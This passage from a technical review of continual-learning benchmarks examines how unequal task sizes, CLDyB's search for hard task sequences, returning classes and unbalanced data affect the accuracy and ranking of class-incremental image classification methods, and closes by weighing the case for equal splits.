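| APER | 86.89 | 87.31 | 87.67 |
| One-A | 87.31 | 88.31 | 88.55 |

With unequal tasks in random order, six of the nine methods lost between 1 and 11 points. DualPrompt's 11-point loss is probably exaggerated, because its 65.09% with 20 equal tasks is oddly high. It scored 57.51% with ten and 56.25% with 40, and the loss measured against those scores would be about 3 points.

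The scores of ACMap, APER and One-A hardly changed. Each ends up with a single adapted network and classifies images using the average features of each class. A prototype classifier on frozen features would score the same in all three columns.

Unequal tasks have two effects that work against each other. Large tasks let the network train on more classes together. Ten equal tasks cover 450 of the 4,950 pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, while the unequal sizes listed above cover 1,197, or 24%. Small tasks, on the other hand, teach very little. If the softmax runs only over the current task's classes and there is just one, the probability of the correct class is

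P = exp(s) / exp(s) = 1

whatever its score s is. The cross-entropy loss is then −log 1 = 0, its gradient is zero, and the network learns nothing from the 500 images.

These opposing effects may explain why more unequal task sizes didn't steadily lower the scores. Zhang and He also ran ten-task splits with milder and more extreme inequality, apparently on CIFAR-100. By their formula, the largest task would have roughly 29, 40 and 54 classes in the three versions. EASE scored 87.02%, 86.90% and 87.52% on these, respectively, and One-A scored 86.83%, 88.23% and 88.32%.

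The position of the large tasks can matter as much as their size. On unequally split CIFAR-100, L2P scored 64.63% when the tasks came in random order and 76.16% when the largest came first. On ImageNet-R in 40 unequal tasks, the same change in order raised APER from 54.61% to 62.79%, which makes sense because APER trains only on the first task. CL-LoRA lost 16 points on CUB-200 when the largest came first.

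An engineer could avoid unequal tasks by splitting each large one into small equal tasks. Zhang and He tried this with EASE on CIFAR-100 and found that it lowered accuracy. Splitting a task of 40 classes into four tasks of ten reduces the number of pairs of classes that train together from 780 to 180 and creates more updates during which the network can forget.

In the self-supervised experiments in *CLIMB* (Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort, 2026), unequal tasks made very little difference. The network learned, without labels, to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. It saw the images in a single stream, with a store of 2,500 old ones. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on labelled images of all the classes.

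The CLIMB paper compared 20 tasks of five classes each with 20 tasks of between one and 12 classes. CLIMB's final accuracy was 44.09% with equal tasks and 43.59% with unequal ones on CIFAR-100, and 52.92% and 52.19% on ImageNet-100. The accuracy of four competing methods changed by at most about two points, and the ranking of the five methods did not change on either dataset. A sixth method, which ran with a different memory and computing budget, fell from 43.01% to 39.65% on CIFAR-100.

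A task with a single class doesn't stop this kind of learning, because the loss compares images rather than classes. The final classifier also learns all the classes together, so it isn't biased towards recent ones. The experiment therefore shows that the features can survive unequal tasks, but it doesn't test a classifier that learns in stages. The tasks were also less unequal than in Zhang and He's splits.

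Even here, unequal tasks raised the standard deviation between runs for all five methods on both datasets (for CLIMB on ImageNet-100, from 1.14 to 2.55 points). Lefebvre and colleagues used 20 runs for the unequal splits and five for the equal ones.

### Searching for hard sequences

If the number of classes is a poor measure of difficulty, a benchmark could measure difficulty directly and choose its tasks accordingly. Chen and colleagues do this in CLDyB (continual learning on dynamic benchmarks). They collected 26 datasets with 2,403 classes and about 2.5 million images. Their main experiments use the 22 photographic datasets, which have 2,043 classes and cover food, animals, buildings, aircraft, satellite views and more. They analyze the other four, which contain AI-generated pictures, separately.

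Each sequence has ten tasks of 20 classes. There are about 6 × 10^47 ways to choose 20 classes out of 2,043, so CLDyB has to narrow the choice before it can search. After a random first task, it builds each new task as follows:

1. Calculate the average feature vector of every remaining class, using the networks as they are at that point, and measure the similarity of every pair of classes.
2. Pick a class at random, then keep adding the class with the highest product of similarities to those already chosen, until there are 20. Repeat this to get many candidate tasks.
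3. Group the candidates by how well each method's current features handle them, and sample from all the groups, so that the candidates are difficult in different ways.
4. Choose among the remaining candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. It tries out a candidate by training the networks on it and on one possible task after it, and measures how badly they do.
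5. Train every method on the chosen task and start again.

The second step tends to produce tasks like the one with five trees. Suppose the task already contains maple and oak, and the candidates are pine and willow. If pine has a similarity of 0.7 to both, the product of its similarities is 0.49. If willow has a similarity of 0.9 to maple and 0.5 to oak, its product is 0.45. CLDyB adds pine because its product is higher.

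The search in the fourth step maximizes a reward:

R = forgetting − learning accuracy

Forgetting here is backward transfer with the sign reversed. By the identity from the section on measurement, the reward equals −A + F/t, where A is the final accuracy, F the forgetting and t the number of tasks so far. In that section's three-task example, the reward is 38 − 88 = −50, which equals −62.7 + 38/3 up to rounding. "Difficult" therefore means roughly "produces low final accuracy".

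Chen and colleagues searched for one sequence that would challenge five methods at once, then tested four other methods on it. Averaged over all nine, final accuracy was 26% lower than on random sequences from the same pool, and retention (forgetting with the sign reversed) was 9% lower. They don't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If the figures are points, the identity implies that about 18 of the 26 come from learning each task less well and about 8 from forgetting more. The search would then mostly have found classes that are hard to tell apart, which is a different problem from forgetting.

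### Whether harder sequences rank methods better

A benchmark can be harder without being more useful. Chen and colleagues tested usefulness by ranking seven methods on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R, their common sequence and held-out data. The held-out data consisted of randomly ordered tasks from datasets they had not used elsewhere. The table gives final accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CLDyB | Held-out data |
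|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDe-Prompt | 92.6 | 75.1 | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| RanPAC | 92.2 | 78.1 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| SLCA | 91.5 | 77.0 | 56.2 | 80.3 |
| Plain replay | 67.9 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 79.9 |
| LAE | 85.6 | 72.7 | 48.1 | 71.1 |
| DualPrompt | 86.5 | 68.1 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
| PGP | 86.9 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 68.7 |

CLDyB's ranking of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the ranking on the held-out data, where 1 means an identical ranking, and differed only in the order of DualPrompt and PGP. The rank correlation was 0.643 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R.

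Seven methods are very few for such a comparison, and much of the gap comes from plain replay, which ranked fourth on the held-out data and on CLDyB but last on both standard benchmarks. Ranking only the other six gives correlations of 0.943 for CLDyB and 0.771 for each standard benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that only CLDyB's correlation was statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is significantly higher than the other two.

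The source of the scores is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues ran the CLDyB and held-out experiments themselves, but copied the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R scores from other papers. Those papers may have used different training settings or, for plain replay, a different number of stored images. Some of the closer agreement between CLDyB and the held-out data may come from using the same code for both. Running all seven methods on the standard benchmarks with that code would show whether this is so. Three of the seven (HiDe-Prompt, RanPAC and PGP) were also used in the search for the common sequence, though the first two still ranked highest.

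### Hard for which method?

Chen and colleagues also searched for the hardest task sequence for each method separately. For LAE and for AFEC, which penalizes changes to important weights, the search tended to choose dissimilar tasks. For plain replay and CLSER, both of which store old images, it tended to choose similar tasks.

They suggest that LAE and AFEC do poorly when a very different task requires large changes to the network, because LAE averages its weights over time and AFEC limits how much they change. Storing images helps in that situation, but a small store is perhaps less useful when the new classes closely resemble the old ones. Whatever the reason, the same order of tasks can be much harder for one method than for another, which may also help explain why studies of task order disagree about whether placing similar tasks next to each other helps or hurts.

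This makes CLDyB's results harder to compare when each method is tested on its own worst sequence, because the sequences differ. Testing the methods on a common sequence solves this, but a fixed sequence that was hard for the methods of 2025 may be easier for a new method with different weaknesses. It would also be a static benchmark, the kind CLDyB was meant to replace.

Chen and colleagues respond by continuing to add data. They noticed that the search favoured tasks with animals, so they used an image generator to make pictures of new animal species. The search often picked the generated classes, and accuracy fell further. Some of that drop may come from changes of style, because the generated images include sketches and paintings.

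### Clean boundaries, classes that never return and balanced data

Benchmarks with equal splits usually also simplify the problem by giving the learner the task boundaries, never repeating a class in a later task, and using a similar number of images for every class.

Many methods depend on knowing the task boundary. Distillation, for instance, copies the old network just before a new task starts. If new classes appear gradually, there is no obvious moment to make the copy. CLIMB avoids the problem by keeping a second network with weights θ′ and updating it after every small batch of images:

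θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

θ stands for the weights of the network in training. The second network slowly tracks the first, so it reflects the first network's recent past. With the second network, CLIMB scored 52.92% on ImageNet-100, compared with 51.45% when it used the network from the previous training step. The difference was not statistically significant.

Nasri, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models*, tested two alternatives to equal-sized tasks. In the first, each task has a random number of new classes. In the second, classes can also return, so dogs might appear in the first task and again much later. Their method, CLARE, passes images through a frozen CLIP network and trains a small classifier on a limited store of images. It did best with equal tasks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and about equally well in all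 three settings on CIFAR-10.

The CLARE paper attributes the advantage of equal tasks to its store of images, which stays balanced when every task brings the same number of classes. This seems right, because CLARE's classifier trains only on the stored images. The results are therefore mainly about managing a store and can't show how much returning classes would help a network that trains on the full stream. In principle they should help, since new pictures of a returning class, such as dogs, serve as replay.

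Returning classes also make forgetting harder to measure. An accuracy matrix has one column per task, but a class that appears in three tasks has no single moment at which the network learned it. Nasri and colleagues instead average the drop in overall accuracy from each stage to the next. In this sum, all the intermediate accuracies cancel out, which leaves

(accuracy after task 1 − accuracy after task K) / K

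for K tasks. A fall from 95% to 65% over 20 tasks gives 1.5, whatever happened in between. With random task sizes, the starting accuracy depends heavily on chance, because the first task may contain two classes or 20.

In *Universal Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) mix class-incremental with domain-incremental learning. Each task may bring new classes, new image styles or both, in unpredictable numbers, so a class first seen in photographs can return in drawings. The average entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, was 2.89, compared with 2.21 in an earlier setting that also mixes classes and styles but fixes the amount of new material per task. Assuming natural logarithms, this is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 18 equally likely answers instead of nine. The tasks still have clear boundaries.

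Balanced data may be the most important of these simplifications. Zhang and He repeated their experiment with unequal tasks and varying numbers of images per class. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy fell from 86.47% to 78.91% for APER, from 86.90% to 81.20% for EASE, and from 86.53% to 64.41% for SEMA. One-A lost its lead and finished at 81.05%, just behind EASE. Some of this loss presumably comes from having fewer training images overall.

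### The case for equal splits

Nasri and colleagues criticize the standard benchmarks as unrealistic, yet they also call balanced experiments indispensable for studying forgetting. If accuracy drops more after the sixth of ten equal tasks than after the fifth, the number of new classes can't be the reason. When task sizes, boundaries and image counts all vary together, the cause of a drop is much harder to find. Zhang and He follow the same logic in their main experiments, varying the task sizes but keeping the number of images per class fixed.

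Equal-sized tasks also simplify the usual scores, because on CIFAR-100 averaging over tasks then gives the same result as averaging over images. Zhang and He point out that average incremental accuracy also suits tasks with equal numbers of classes, and they switch to a weighted average in one of their comparisons.

A random equal split takes one shuffle that other teams can repeat, whereas CLDyB has to train its methods on many tasks that never make it into the final sequence, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of compute. Unequal splits take less compute than CLDyB, but they need more repetitions because results vary more between runs.

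In Zhang and He's results for CUB-200, equal splits mostly lead to the right choice of method. Moving from equal tasks to unequal tasks in random order leaves the ranking of the nine methods unchanged except for EASE, which drops from second to fourth, and the top four were within half a point of each other on the equal split. But EASE finishes 5 points behind One-A on the unequal tasks, compared with 0.2 points on the equal ones. Anyone who expects to add classes in irregular batches therefore has a reason to test the leading methods on an unequal split as well.
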